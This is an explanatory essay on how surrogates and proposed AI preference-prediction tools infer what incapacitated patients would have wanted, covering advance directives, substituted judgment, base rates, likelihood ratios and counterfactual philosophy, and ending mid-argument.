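# Inferring the Preferences of People Who Have Lost Decision-Making Capacity: What Statements and Records Can Support a Machine's Prediction

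## Deciding for someone who cannot decide

Adults ordinarily decide for themselves whether to accept a medical treatment. When illness or injury takes away that ability, temporarily or permanently, someone else has to decide. In many parts of the world, that person has a duty to choose what the patient would have chosen, so the decision depends on evidence of what the patient said, signed, wrote, believed and did. Relatives usually supply most of this evidence from memory. Since 2007, researchers have proposed several kinds of software that would supply some of it or predict the patient's choice.

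*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case that such software would have to handle. S, a married woman of 26, collapses at home, and the ambulance crew finds her in cardiac arrest. She survives, but lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain, and after six months of hospital care and rehabilitation she has barely recovered. She is diagnosed with a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has periods of wakefulness but shows no sign of awareness. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration, and her doctors discuss with the family whether to continue it or to withdraw it and let her die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

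### Capacity and surrogates

*Capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A man may be able to say which of his daughters should speak for him but unable, that same morning, to weigh the risks of heart surgery. Capacity can also be lost and regained. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, list trauma, delirium and stroke among the causes of temporary incapacity, and they cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked capacity when a key medical decision had to be made. Among psychiatric inpatients, the averages are around 40 to 45 per cent. S is an extreme case of this common problem, because many of these patients will recover and can then say what they think of the decision, whereas S may never do so.

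A *surrogate* is the person who decides in the patient's place, and may be a relative, a friend, or someone the patient appointed. If the patient appointed nobody, clinicians in most US states use a standard ranking of relationships to identify the surrogate, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). Such a ranking can settle whether the hospital turns first to S's husband or to her parents, but it doesn't help answer the question they disagree about.

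Shalowitz and colleagues mention several reasons why medicine relies on families: respect for the people closest to the patient, the comfort that a role in the decision may give them, their knowledge of the patient, and that patients seem to want their families to decide. But surrogates misjudge the patient's wishes in about a third of the hypothetical cases that researchers put to them, which weakens the appeal to knowledge. Many also feel guilty after making a real decision and doubt whether they chose rightly.

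### Directives and the two standards

An *advance directive* is a document that a person makes while she has capacity, for use after she loses it. An instructional directive states treatment wishes, for example "no tube feeding if my doctors agree that I will not regain awareness". A proxy directive names a surrogate. One document can do both. A proxy directive on its own gives the surrogate authority but almost no information about which treatments the person would want, though a woman's choice of her sister over her husband may be some evidence of her wishes.

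Most people never write either kind of directive. Yadav and colleagues (2017), whom Funer and Hempeler cite, estimated that about one in three US adults had a directive of any type. Few 26-year-olds expect to need one. Existing directives are often vague or address a different situation from the one that has arisen.

A surrogate without a usable directive has two standards. One is *substituted judgment*, under which she chooses as the patient would if he had capacity. Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient who may need dialysis. The surrogate tries to work out what he would have decided in those circumstances, regardless of what she would want for herself or thinks is wise for him.

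*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article mainly about children, separates this standard into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have decided, in the present circumstances and with capacity?) and a normative claim that the right course is to do whatever the patient would have decided. Evidence can help only with the question. Someone could accept that S would have refused tube feeding and still think that her family's well-being should count for something in the decision. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that view and take no stand on it, but they note a reply by Berger (2005), who argues that most people care how their own treatment affects their families. If so, a good answer to the counterfactual question already gives the family's well-being much of the weight that objectors want it to have.

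The other standard is *best interests*, which Funer and Hempeler describe as the surrogate choosing what would benefit the patient most, based on what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. Broader versions count the patient's own known wishes as part of what is good for her, so on those versions the evidence about S matters whichever standard her family applies.

Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order:

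1. Follow the treatment preferences that the patient expressed while she had capacity, ideally in a directive or in a planning conversation with clinicians.
2. If she expressed none, use substituted judgment, working from her values, her earlier life choices and her remarks on related subjects.
3. If she never had capacity, or if nobody knows anything about her preferences or values, choose in her best interests.

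S's family starts at the second step. The boundaries between the steps are not always clear, however. A planning conversation with a doctor belongs to the first step and a remark on a related subject to the second, but something S said to her husband in the car about a neighbour on a ventilator could belong to either. If read strictly, the third step would hardly ever apply to an adult who once had capacity, because somebody nearly always knows something about her values. In practice, people must move on to best interests when the evidence is too thin, and the order includes no rule for how much evidence is enough.

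People also do not treat a directive as settling the matter, at least when asked about invented patients. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues gave 5,965 people written cases about seriously ill older adults and asked what the surrogate should choose, according to HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026). For patients with dementia and no directive, respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment in 15.6 per cent of cases. A directive requesting such treatment raised the figure to 41.0 per cent, so most recommendations still went against the directive. For patients without dementia, the figures were 38.9 and 66.3 per cent. Directives requesting comfort care only were followed much more often, with respondents recommending life-sustaining treatment against them in 7.6 per cent of cases with dementia and 14.4 per cent without.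 Because the survey measured advice about fictional patients, it is evidence of how much weight people give a directive but not of what such patients would want.

### Values, preferences and choices

Much of the difficulty in a case like S's comes from failing to distinguish what a person cares about, what she would prefer in some situation, and what she has decided.

A *value* is something a person cares about in general, such as "independence matters to me". A *preference* ranks the options in a described situation, for example "no ventilator if I cannot recover speech". A *choice* is an act, such as signing a refusal of treatment or telling the doctor no.

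Inferring a preference from a value requires facts and weights. Suppose S often said that independence mattered to her. Her husband concludes that she would have found years of tube feeding intolerable. Her parents answer that she also never gave up on anything, and that she would have wanted every chance of regaining her independence. Both sides could be right that she valued independence, but that doesn't settle how she would have ranked it against staying alive, a religious belief, or a small chance of recovery. People who would refuse the treatment may be almost as likely to say they value independence as people who would accept it, in which case the remark hardly helps to predict her choice.

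A person's choice can also differ from her preference. Schwan, a critic of the software that Earp and colleagues propose, asks whether it should predict the choice a person would make or the option that best fits her values and commitments. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* with the example of a patient who has a morbid fear of needles. With capacity, she would have refused intravenous medicine out of fear, even though refusing might defeat everything else she wanted from her treatment. Earp and colleagues side with Schwan and say that a predictor should aim for the treatment consistent with her deeper values.

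That position is reasonable, but it departs from the plain wording of substituted judgment, which is about what the patient would choose. It also complicates testing. If a researcher asks healthy volunteers what they would choose and scores the software against their answers, the score measures agreement with their choices, including any influence of fear on those choices. Earp and colleagues expect the two targets to coincide in most cases. They may well be right, but they don't measure how often this happens.

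The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, argue that an advance directive is more than good evidence of what a person would choose. Someone who makes a directive exercises authority over their own treatment, somewhat as someone who signs a will disposes of property. Merely having a preference does not exercise that authority, so on this account even a perfectly accurate prediction that S would have refused tube feeding lacks the authority of a signed refusal. The argument gives a reason to put directives first in the order, but it leaves open what to do for S, who made no such choice and whose preferences can only be inferred from indirect evidence.

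### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two numbers together show how strong such an inference is. The first is the *base rate*, the share of a relevant group that holds a given preference. Shalowitz and colleagues report a national survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who knew only that S is an adult might start with a 75 per cent probability that she would refuse. The figure is good enough for an example, but it fits her imperfectly because a vegetative state is not a coma, Earp and colleagues do not say that her chance of recovery is zero, and the survey is about two decades old or more.

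The *likelihood ratio* measures what a piece of evidence adds. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the person would refuse the treatment, divided by the probability of finding it if she would accept:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if she would refuse) ÷ P(evidence, if she would accept)

Suppose S's husband remembers her saying "never let them do that to me" after visiting a relative in intensive care. Suppose also that 40 per cent of people who would refuse have said something similar to their spouse, and that 10 per cent of people who would accept have too. (Both percentages are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 10, or 4. For 1,000 people like S, the numbers are as follows.

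| | Would refuse | Would accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Made such a remark | 300 | 25 | 325 |

Of the 325 people who made the remark, 300, or 92 per cent, would refuse. Using odds gives the same result faster. The odds of refusal start at 750 to 250, or 3 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 12 to 1, which means 12 out of 13, or 92 per cent.

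This remark obviously fits with refusal, but how far it raises the probability of refusal depends on how much more likely people who would refuse are to say it than people who would accept. A remark that almost everybody makes at a hospital bedside has a ratio close to 1, however strongly the speaker put it. The result also depends on how common refusal is. If only 20 per cent of people would refuse a treatment, the odds of refusal start at 1 to 4, and the husband's memory brings them to even.

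Evidence that S would accept is treated the same way. Suppose that the parents recall S insisting that where there is life there is hope, and that 15 per cent of refusers and 30 per cent of accepters say such things. The ratio is one half, which lowers the odds of refusal from 12 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. On these invented figures, both sides of the family can be telling the truth, and S would still probably refuse.

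Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if, among people with the same preference, those who make one remark are no more likely than the rest to make the other. If the husband and a sister both report the same remark from the same evening, the sister's report makes it more certain that S said it. But it adds very little evidence about what S wanted, so multiplying by 4 again would be a mistake.

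Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. S left no directive, and one of her parents might argue that she would have written one if she felt strongly about refusing treatment. Suppose that at her age 10 per cent of refusers have a directive, against 2 per cent of accepters. Then 90 per cent of refusers and 98 per cent of accepters have none, which gives a ratio of about 0.92. The missing directive therefore supports the parent's argument only slightly, lowering the probability of refusal from 75 per cent to about 73.

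Families do not have percentages like these, and they would not want to do sums at a bedside. But anyone who says that a remark settles the matter is implicitly assuming something about both percentages, and usually about the base rate too. Even with the right figures, the decision requires a moral judgment. In the table, 25 of the 325 people who made the remark would have wanted the treatment that keeps them alive. Whether that is too many is a moral question about how to weigh withholding treatment from people who would want it against giving it to people who would not.

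### Three proposed systems

Under substituted judgment, part of a surrogate's job is to report the patient's likely wishes, which makes software a possible surrogate. In the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, researchers asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could serve as a patient's surrogate. Four answered no and the fifth changed the subject. The human ethicist was more open to the idea, saying a chatbot might qualify if it could convey the patient's likely wishes and not simply its own opinion.

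The oldest of the current proposals is the *population-based predictor* (PPP), which would predict a patient's choice from the stated choices of people with similar characteristics. It would supply a base rate for a narrower group than adults in general. Rid and Wendler (2014) examined whether a PPP was feasible in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*.

A *personalised predictor* (P4) would use material by or about the patient herself. Large language models are programs that generate text from statistical patterns in a huge body of writing. Earp and colleagues propose training one further on the patient's emails, posts and health records.

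*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) proposes a *retriever* (PPR) that would search the same sort of material for relevant statements and show them word for word, with date, context and source, grouped by whether they support or oppose the treatment. It would make no prediction, so the family and the clinicians would have to judge the likelihood ratios themselves.

The choice between these designs could matter a good deal in S's case. Earp and colleagues imagine a PPP predicting that most young women of her background would not want continued tube feeding, while a P4 trained on her own writing indicates a high chance that she would. Her husband and her parents could then each cite a prediction that supports their position.

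None of this has got far beyond proposals and early experiments, and the retriever, the newest idea, exists only as a design. Earp and colleagues called their proposal "theoretical only" in January 2024, and in April 2026 they reported that they had still not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. Starke and colleagues (2025) had already published a proof of concept in *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, using somewhat different machine-learning methods. They reported an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, similar to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. In March 2026, Funer and Hempeler wrote that studies of technical feasibility had only just begun. Neither they nor Earp and colleagues report any hospital using a preference predictor to make decisions about patients.

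Hospitals already use AI in the care of seriously ill people, but for other purposes. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota runs a tool that flags inpatients who may need palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. In a randomised trial, timely referrals rose by 44 per cent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion*. The tool draws on signals such as pain, stress on caregivers and conversations about the goals of care. It lists patients whom the palliative team should consider seeing, but does not estimate what any of them would choose.

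Other software already helps people state their wishes before they lose capacity. Funer and Hempeler point to websites such as PREPARE for Your Care, which takes users through their values and treatment preferences and helps them document the result. They would put more of the field's effort into such tools, so that fewer families end up in S's family's position, and would keep predictors for the remaining cases. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success, and that it makes sense to develop other methods alongside them.

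## Which preference is being predicted: past, present or hypothetical

People who propose preference predictors write about what a patient wanted, wants and would want, sometimes in the same paragraph. These are three different facts, and strong evidence about one may be weak evidence about the others.

### One patient, three answers

Mr Hall, an invented 78-year-old patient, has advanced dementia and a badly infected foot. His doctors could amputate below the knee, which would probably save his life. They could give him antibiotics through a drip in hospital, which might work but probably won't. Or they could send him home with pain relief, and he would probably die within weeks.

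Three years ago, before he lost capacity, a patient told his doctor that he would take any medicine but would never let anyone amputate his leg. He was expressing his *prior preference*, the ranking of the options that he held when he last had capacity. A prior preference is a fact about the past, but it concerns the situation as the person imagined it then, and a person may never have formed one about the treatment in question.

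Today he pulls out the drip and keeps asking to go home. His *present preference* is what he wants now, so far as he can still want things or show that he does. It may change within a day, and it may have little to do with the decision, since he can want the needle out of his arm without having any view about his infection.

Mr Hall's *counterfactual preference* is what he would choose about the present situation if he had capacity. Since he lost capacity, his brother has had the same operation and now walks his dog every day on an artificial leg. If Mr Hall could understand this, and that the antibiotics will probably fail, he might well accept the amputation.

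So his prior preference points to antibiotics, his present preference to going home, and his counterfactual preference, perhaps, to surgery. S, the young woman in a vegetative state, has no detectable present preference, and at 26 she may never have formed a prior one about tube feeding. A prediction about her must therefore rely almost entirely on her counterfactual preference.

A likelihood ratio can't be interpreted until someone specifies which of these preferences it is about. Suppose that, among confused patients on a drip, 60 per cent of those who would refuse antibiotics if they had capacity pull the drip out, and so do 55 per cent of those who would accept. (Both figures are invented.) Pulling it out is then very weak evidence of a counterfactual preference to refuse, with a ratio of about 1.1. The same act could easily have a ratio of 10 or more as evidence that Mr Hall doesn't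 want the drip in his arm this afternoon.

Advocates of the software also switch between hypothetical and past preferences. Earp and colleagues define substituted judgment as deciding as the patient would if they had capacity, then explain that this bases the decision on the preferences and values the patient held when last autonomous. The two lead to the same decision for many patients, but may not for Mr Hall.

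### What the "if" leaves open

A patient's counterfactual preference is what he would choose if he had capacity and knew the facts. Philosophers call a statement of this form a counterfactual conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've". The first can be true while the second is false, because the first is about who shot Kennedy and the second is about a course of events that never took place. A patient's records are likewise evidence of what happened, and predicting what he would choose now requires a further inference.

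The sentence doesn't specify whether P knows that he will become impaired again. American courts faced this question in the 1970s. *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa, 2008) retells the case of Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who lost oxygen to the brain during a hernia operation and was left in a vegetative state on a respirator. While he was well, Fox had discussed a similar case and had agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator only if the patient is deeply unconscious and his condition is completely hopeless. The trial judge concluded that Fox, if competent, would tell doctors to remove his respirator.

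The philosopher Edward Wierenga objected in 1983 that a competent Fox would be neither deeply unconscious nor hopeless, so by his own rule he would keep the respirator. In the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, the court had tried to avoid this problem by imagining her "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that she would soon relapse. But a patient who had just recovered miraculously might beg his doctors to wait for another recovery. Nagasawa, following a suggestion by Deborah Barnbaum, repairs the sentence by separating the person who chooses from the person the choice is for: if Fox were able to consent, he would consent to removing the respirator from himself as he actually is, unconscious and without hope.

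That repair works for Fox, and any usable version of the counterfactual needs something like it. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* accepts that this approach may avoid the logical difficulty, but argues that its advocates have not understood why it matters morally what a patient would have chosen.

Imagining Mr Hall with his capacity restored also leaves open which of his traits to hold fixed, such as his lifelong squeamishness, his low mood of recent years and his distrust of surgeons. It is also unclear what to do if illness has changed his values. He used to prize his independence, and now he seems to like being looked after. With capacity restored, the man of three years ago could choose differently from the man of today, if the latter kept his current likings.

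### When there is no fact to find

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed the standard account of when a counterfactual is true. It uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had been the case, B would have been" is true if B holds in the closest worlds where A holds, meaning those that otherwise differ least from ours. So "If Mr Hall had capacity and knew the facts, he would accept the amputation" is true if he accepts it in the closest worlds where he has capacity and knows the facts.

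Sometimes a hypothetical condition holds in several equally close possible worlds, and the outcome differs between them. A standard example is the claim that if the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian. A world where both are Italian seems exactly as close to the actual world as one where both are French. On Lewis's account, it is then false that Bizet would have been Italian and also false that he would not have been. On Stalnaker's account, the claim is true only if it is true whichever of the equally close worlds is chosen, and false only if it is false whichever is chosen, so here it is neither.

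Mr Hall could be in this position. In one possible world he hears the news about his brother and is still too horrified by amputation to agree to it, and in another he hears the news and agrees. If both worlds are equally close to the actual one, there is no fact about what he would choose. This *indeterminacy* differs from ignorance. If he would agree and nobody knows it, an old letter might reveal this, but no letter or other evidence could settle an indeterminate question.

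Indeterminacy can arise because two worlds tie for closest to ours, or because the meaning of "closest" is unsettled. A world that preserves Mr Hall's mood and one that preserves his long-standing values each resemble ours in a different respect, and someone has to specify which respect counts. Doing so removes the second kind of indeterminacy but doesn't resolve a real tie.

Nagasawa argues that settling a surrogate's decision this way is impossible in some actual cases, not merely difficult. His example is John Storar, a man of 52 with a mental age of about 18 months, who needed repeated transfusions for terminal cancer. The trial judge found clear and convincing evidence that Storar would want them stopped if he could decide. But a Storar able to decide would have lived an entirely different life, and it is hard to see what in his actual life could determine what that other man would want.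 The lives of adults who once had capacity provide far more basis for an answer, so the problem affects them less, though it can still arise. Wrigley's *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision-Making* (2011) concludes that claims about what a patient would want will often lack a determinate truth value.

How often the question has no answer depends partly on the theory of counterfactuals. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach has to count freakish outcomes along with normal ones, which makes it indeterminate how good or bad any event is for a person. That would be far too much indeterminacy to be useful, and it would affect the counterfactuals behind ordinary claims about harm as much as those about Mr Hall. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals.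 Part A*, gives a rival account on which a counterfactual can be true despite exceptions, provided they are not too widespread. "He would accept" could then be true even if he refuses in a few of the relevant possible worlds. An even split would still leave no answer, and a forecast needs a way to distinguish such a split from a lack of evidence.

### The objection of Broström, Johansson and Nielsen

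The unsettled "if" is the basis of the best-known conceptual objection to substituted judgment, which Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) set out in *What the patient would have decided*. It doesn't depend on possible worlds. With the help of Broström's own summary in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007), the argument can be put in five steps:

1. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the decision that the patient would actually have made if competent.
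2. What a person would decide depends on how competent they are, and also on their beliefs, values, mood and circumstances at the time.
3. The usual wording specifies only that the patient is competent.
4. Different ways of filling in the rest can lead to different decisions.
5. Neither the wording nor the usual justification of the standard, respect for autonomy, favours one way over the others.

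They conclude that the standard, as usually worded, gives surrogates little or no guidance.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which they defend by considering different versions of the patient one could imagine making the decision. One is the patient at the last moment of competence, but people who decline slowly are often at their worst then. Another is the patient at the height of their powers, which may have been forty years ago. A third is the patient deciding as they characteristically did, but a man who has been mildly depressed for most of his life might characteristically not decide at all. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, which retells the argument before answering it, adds that a blend of several periods, or an idealised patient who is calm and fully informed, is a person who never existed. It isn't obvious how obeying such a person respects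 the actual patient's autonomy.

The fourth step is true of some patients and false of others. If S would have refused tube feeding at 20 and at 26, in good spirits and bad, it makes no difference which S the family imagines. The problem arises only for patients like Mr Hall, whose plausible versions would choose differently. Broström replies that anyone who says the details don't matter will find it hard to maintain that the standard protects a specific value such as self-determination. That is a problem for the justification of substituted judgment, but less of one for prediction, because agreement across all the plausible versions of a patient is useful information whatever the reason for wanting it.

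### Replies

In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) reply that the surrogate should instead pick the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. On this "endorsed life" approach, asking what she would choose is a rule of thumb that usually leads to the same option. Because the standard doesn't depend on a hypothetical patient, nobody has to settle how competent or cheerful that patient would be.

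For Phillips and Wendler, how much weight a surrogate should give a patient's fear of needles depends on why she avoided them. If her religion treats injections as an intrusion into something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline them. If she thought her fear baseless and regretted it, the surrogate has no reason to act on it. Another of their patients loves his family, but he ignores their interests under the stress of medical decisions and always apologises afterwards. A dozen such decisions in his records would be good evidence of what he would choose next time, but poor evidence of the life he valued, since his apologies suggest that he wanted to consider his family's interests.

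They also accept that several options may fit the patient's values equally well, in which case the surrogate has no single right answer. That seems correct, and it may relieve surrogates. If the patient's values have changed, they would follow the most recent ones the patient held while still having capacity, and disregard any the patient is known to have abandoned.

But values alone don't rank the options, as the dispute over S's independence showed, so some of the underdetermination is now in how to weight the values rather than in what the imagined patient would choose. Phillips and Wendler also set aside patients who now express wishes, so their approach, as they present it, doesn't cover how to respond to Mr Hall's requests to go home.

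*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* proposes another approach, in which the surrogate asks, "What would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" Its example is Phil, a retired philosopher devoted to his family and to intellectual life, who became anxious and indecisive in old age and is now permanently unconscious after a stroke. His daughter doesn't have to choose between the confident Phil and the anxious one. She adopts his values, reasons from them herself, and decides to stop the respirator. This approach depends on values being more stable than preferences, and the paper concedes that Alzheimer's disease will produce hard cases. It also suits a machine that retrieves the patient's statements and records better than one that predicts his choice, because a prediction would replace the daughter's own deliberation.

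In *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?* (2007), Broström and Johansson argue that the usual reasons for respecting a person's actual choices do not seem to apply to choices she never made. In his thesis, Broström suggests that asking what the patient would have decided is a way of showing respect for her point of view. On this view, a respectful surrogate tries to get the answer right, but getting it wrong does no moral harm in itself. If he is right, much of the case for more accurate prediction disappears. But a patient who dreaded years on a ventilator would surely have cared whether her surrogate guessed correctly.

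### Margo

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had visited and described. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin then imagines that Margo, while she had capacity, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

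Margo's prior preference is to refuse treatment. Her present preference is harder to state because, although she enjoys her days, she may have no view about antibiotics or about staying alive. To say "she wants treatment" is already to infer a preference from her enjoyment. Her counterfactual preference is what she would choose if she had capacity and knew the relevant facts, including that she is happy. Knowing this might well change her mind if she signed the directive because she expected to be frightened and miserable, but probably wouldn't if she signed because she couldn't bear her life to end in this way, however pleasantly. A remark about her reasons for signing could therefore be stronger evidence of her counterfactual preference than the directive itself.

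Dworkin would honour the directive. His argument uses a distinction between two kinds of interests, which Andersson and Johansson summarise in *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*. *Experiential interests* are in enjoyable experiences, such as listening to music. *Critical interests* are in what makes a life genuinely good, such as close relationships, achievement and integrity, and a person can have them without being aware of them at the time. Dworkin holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own sense of what is important. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision keeps its authority, and her critical interests also count in favour of following it. He allows that there might be other reasons to treat her, but thinks treatment would violate her autonomy.

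Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer and bioethicist, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about the overall shape of their lives, since many take life a day at a time. She adds that people who sign directives may know little about what dementia is like, and that nobody gives them the information or the chance to reconsider that a patient gets before an ordinary medical decision. Dresser would also give priority to Margo's present interests, because the Margo who would die of pneumonia is the one who enjoys her painting. Her points about ignorance and haste weaken the directive as evidence. Dworkin could meet them by supposing a well-informed Margo who signed after long thought, but he and Dresser would still disagree about whose interests come first.

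The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues that autonomy requires the ability to value things, and that a person can do this without grasping her life as a whole. Someone who values an activity thinks it worth caring about and would regard it as a mistake to stop, whereas someone who merely desires it might be content to lose the desire. Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this sense, even if they need help to act on their values. If Margo values painting in this way, her directive cannot simply override her present values. If she only enjoys it, Dworkin's argument has more force. Distress at having done a picture badly would be better evidence that she values painting than a smile at the easel, which could just as easily reflect enjoyment.

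### Is she the same person?

Everyone in that debate assumes that the woman who signed the directive is the same person as the woman who now has pneumonia. Broström reports Dresser and Robertson's (1989) objection that severe dementia can change someone so radically that the patient is no longer the same person. If so, following the directive is not self-determination, because one person has no authority to refuse treatment for another. The objection usually relies on the view that a person continues to exist only through psychological connections such as memory, intention and character, and that dementia destroys these connections.

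The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1988 that we should require only modest psychological continuity for someone to remain the same person, partly because promises, contracts and responsibility for past acts would otherwise be hard to sustain. By this standard, most people with dementia are still themselves. Damage severe enough to fall below it would usually leave no person at all. Following the directive would then wrong no second person, and the signer's interests could survive, as those of someone who leaves a will survive death. Phillips and Wendler likewise say that an injury hardly ever destroys one person and leaves enough function for another to emerge.

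Buchanan's answer addresses the claim about identity, but a patient who falls below his threshold may still feel pain and pleasure, which matter whether or not she is the same person. If the identity objection succeeded, it would also undermine prediction. Margo's old letters would be evidence about somebody else, so a predictor trained on them would be using the views of a stranger, or at best a close relative.

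### The United Nations standard

A rival target comes from human rights law. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the disability convention's article on equal recognition before the law. The committee holds that poor decision-making ability never justifies taking away a person's legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make decisions that count in law. It wants states to replace substitute decision-making with support for people to make their own decisions. If others still cannot determine what a person wants after significant efforts, they must use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

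This target is what the person wills and prefers as she is, rather than what she would want if she had capacity. The interpreter uses any evidence of her present will and preferences, including gestures, habits, relationships and earlier statements. Mr Hall's requests to go home would be evidence of the preference being predicted, and not just a clue to what he would say if he had capacity. Earlier wishes still matter, since the committee treats advance planning as a form of support. But it says that the person should decide when a directive takes effect, and that a finding of incapacity should not trigger it.

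The committee does not explain how to interpret someone whose directive and present behaviour conflict, as Margo's do. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed reading "will" as a person's deeper and more lasting commitments and "preferences" as what she wants at the moment. On that reading, the best interpretation of Margo could still favour her directive, so the old dispute remains. General comments also don't bind states, many of which keep the capacity tests that the committee rejects. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, which Andersson and Johansson describe, retains best interests but includes in them what the patient would have wanted.

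### What a training label would have to record

A predictor learns to reproduce its *training labels*, the recorded answers in its training data, whatever its developers call its output. Past, present and hypothetical preferences therefore each require a different kind of label.

| Target | What the label must record | What researchers can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Prior preference | The person's answer, given with capacity, about a described situation, with its date | Survey answers, directives, notes of planning conversations |
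| Present preference | What the person wants at a particular time after losing capacity | Words, gestures and behaviour, recorded repeatedly by people who know the person |
| Counterfactual preference | The choice the person would make about the actual situation, under stated conditions | Only substitutes, such as answers given just before incapacity or after recovery |
| Endorsed life | Every option that fits the life the person valued | The person's own judgments, made with capacity, of which options fit and which of their habits they regret |
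| Best interpretation of will and preferences | An interpretation that takes in past and present expressions | A reading worked out with the person and their supporters, and revised as they respond |

Most existing data belong in the first row. Shalowitz and colleagues quote a typical question, in which a healthy volunteer imagines having been in a coma for months after a stroke and says what they would have told the doctor about resuscitation. The answer is an actual preference, held on the day of the survey, about an imagined situation. Broström warns against confusing this with a hypothetical preference, which is what the person would want if the situation arose and they could consider it. The two may differ even for someone who answered carefully, because people's answers can change with time and illness.

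Patients who recover can say what they would have chosen, so their answers seem closer to a counterfactual label. But they answer knowing how things turned out, and only survivors can be asked. Earp and colleagues add that nobody can be sure a recovered patient's answer matches what she would have said before losing capacity. They suggest comparing predictions with answers collected shortly before incapacity and, where possible, again after recovery. This would show how far the earlier and later answers agree, but agreement would not prove that either matches what the patient would have chosen.

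A label for the counterfactual preference also has to state what the patient is assumed to know about the prognosis, which period of life the values come from, and whether fears the patient regretted still count. Where plausible versions of these conditions lead to different choices, the correct label is "no single answer", which a data set limited to "accept" and "refuse" can't record. A program trained on such data would have to assign a probability to Mr Hall accepting the amputation, even if there is no fact about what he would choose that could make it correct.

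## Advance directives as evidence

Of everything most patients leave behind, a signed directive is the closest to the label a predictor needs, because it records the person's own answer about treatment, given while she had capacity. It is also an instruction, so a family may follow it because the patient decided, or for the separate reason that it probably matches what she wants.

Mrs Lind, an invented patient, signed a short form at 70 that refuses "life support if there is no reasonable hope of recovery". She is now 76. A stroke three months ago left her unable to speak or follow a conversation, and she has caught pneumonia. Her doctors think that about ten days on a ventilator would probably get her through the pneumonia, but they don't expect the effects of the stroke to improve much.

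### Authority and evidence

Mrs Lind's advance directive refuses a ventilator. Her daughter could treat the directive as her mother's decision and refuse the ventilator on that basis, which is the authority Buchanan and Brock claim for directives. Or she could treat it as evidence of what her mother would want and weigh it with everything else she knows about her.

An advance directive's value as evidence can differ from its force as an instruction. Suppose Mrs Lind told a neighbour last spring that she had changed her mind, but never altered the form. The form is now poor evidence of her preference, yet it may still stand as an instruction because she never revoked it. If she had instead filled in the form and left it unsigned in a drawer, it would be nearly as good a guide to her wishes as a signed one, but she would not have given anyone an instruction.

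A likelihood ratio measures only the evidential role, and a prediction can fill only that role. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, concludes that software like the P4 cannot show respect for an incapacitated patient's autonomy, because respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. His argument, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reconstruct it, runs roughly as follows:

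1. Suppose that choosing in line with a patient's presumed values is enough to respect her autonomy when she cannot choose.
2. Then it should also be enough when she can.
3. But a doctor might reasonably presume that a competent patient would prefer to receive a placebo without being told. By the same reasoning, he would respect her autonomy by deceiving her.
4. He plainly would not, so matching someone's presumed values is not a way of respecting her autonomy.

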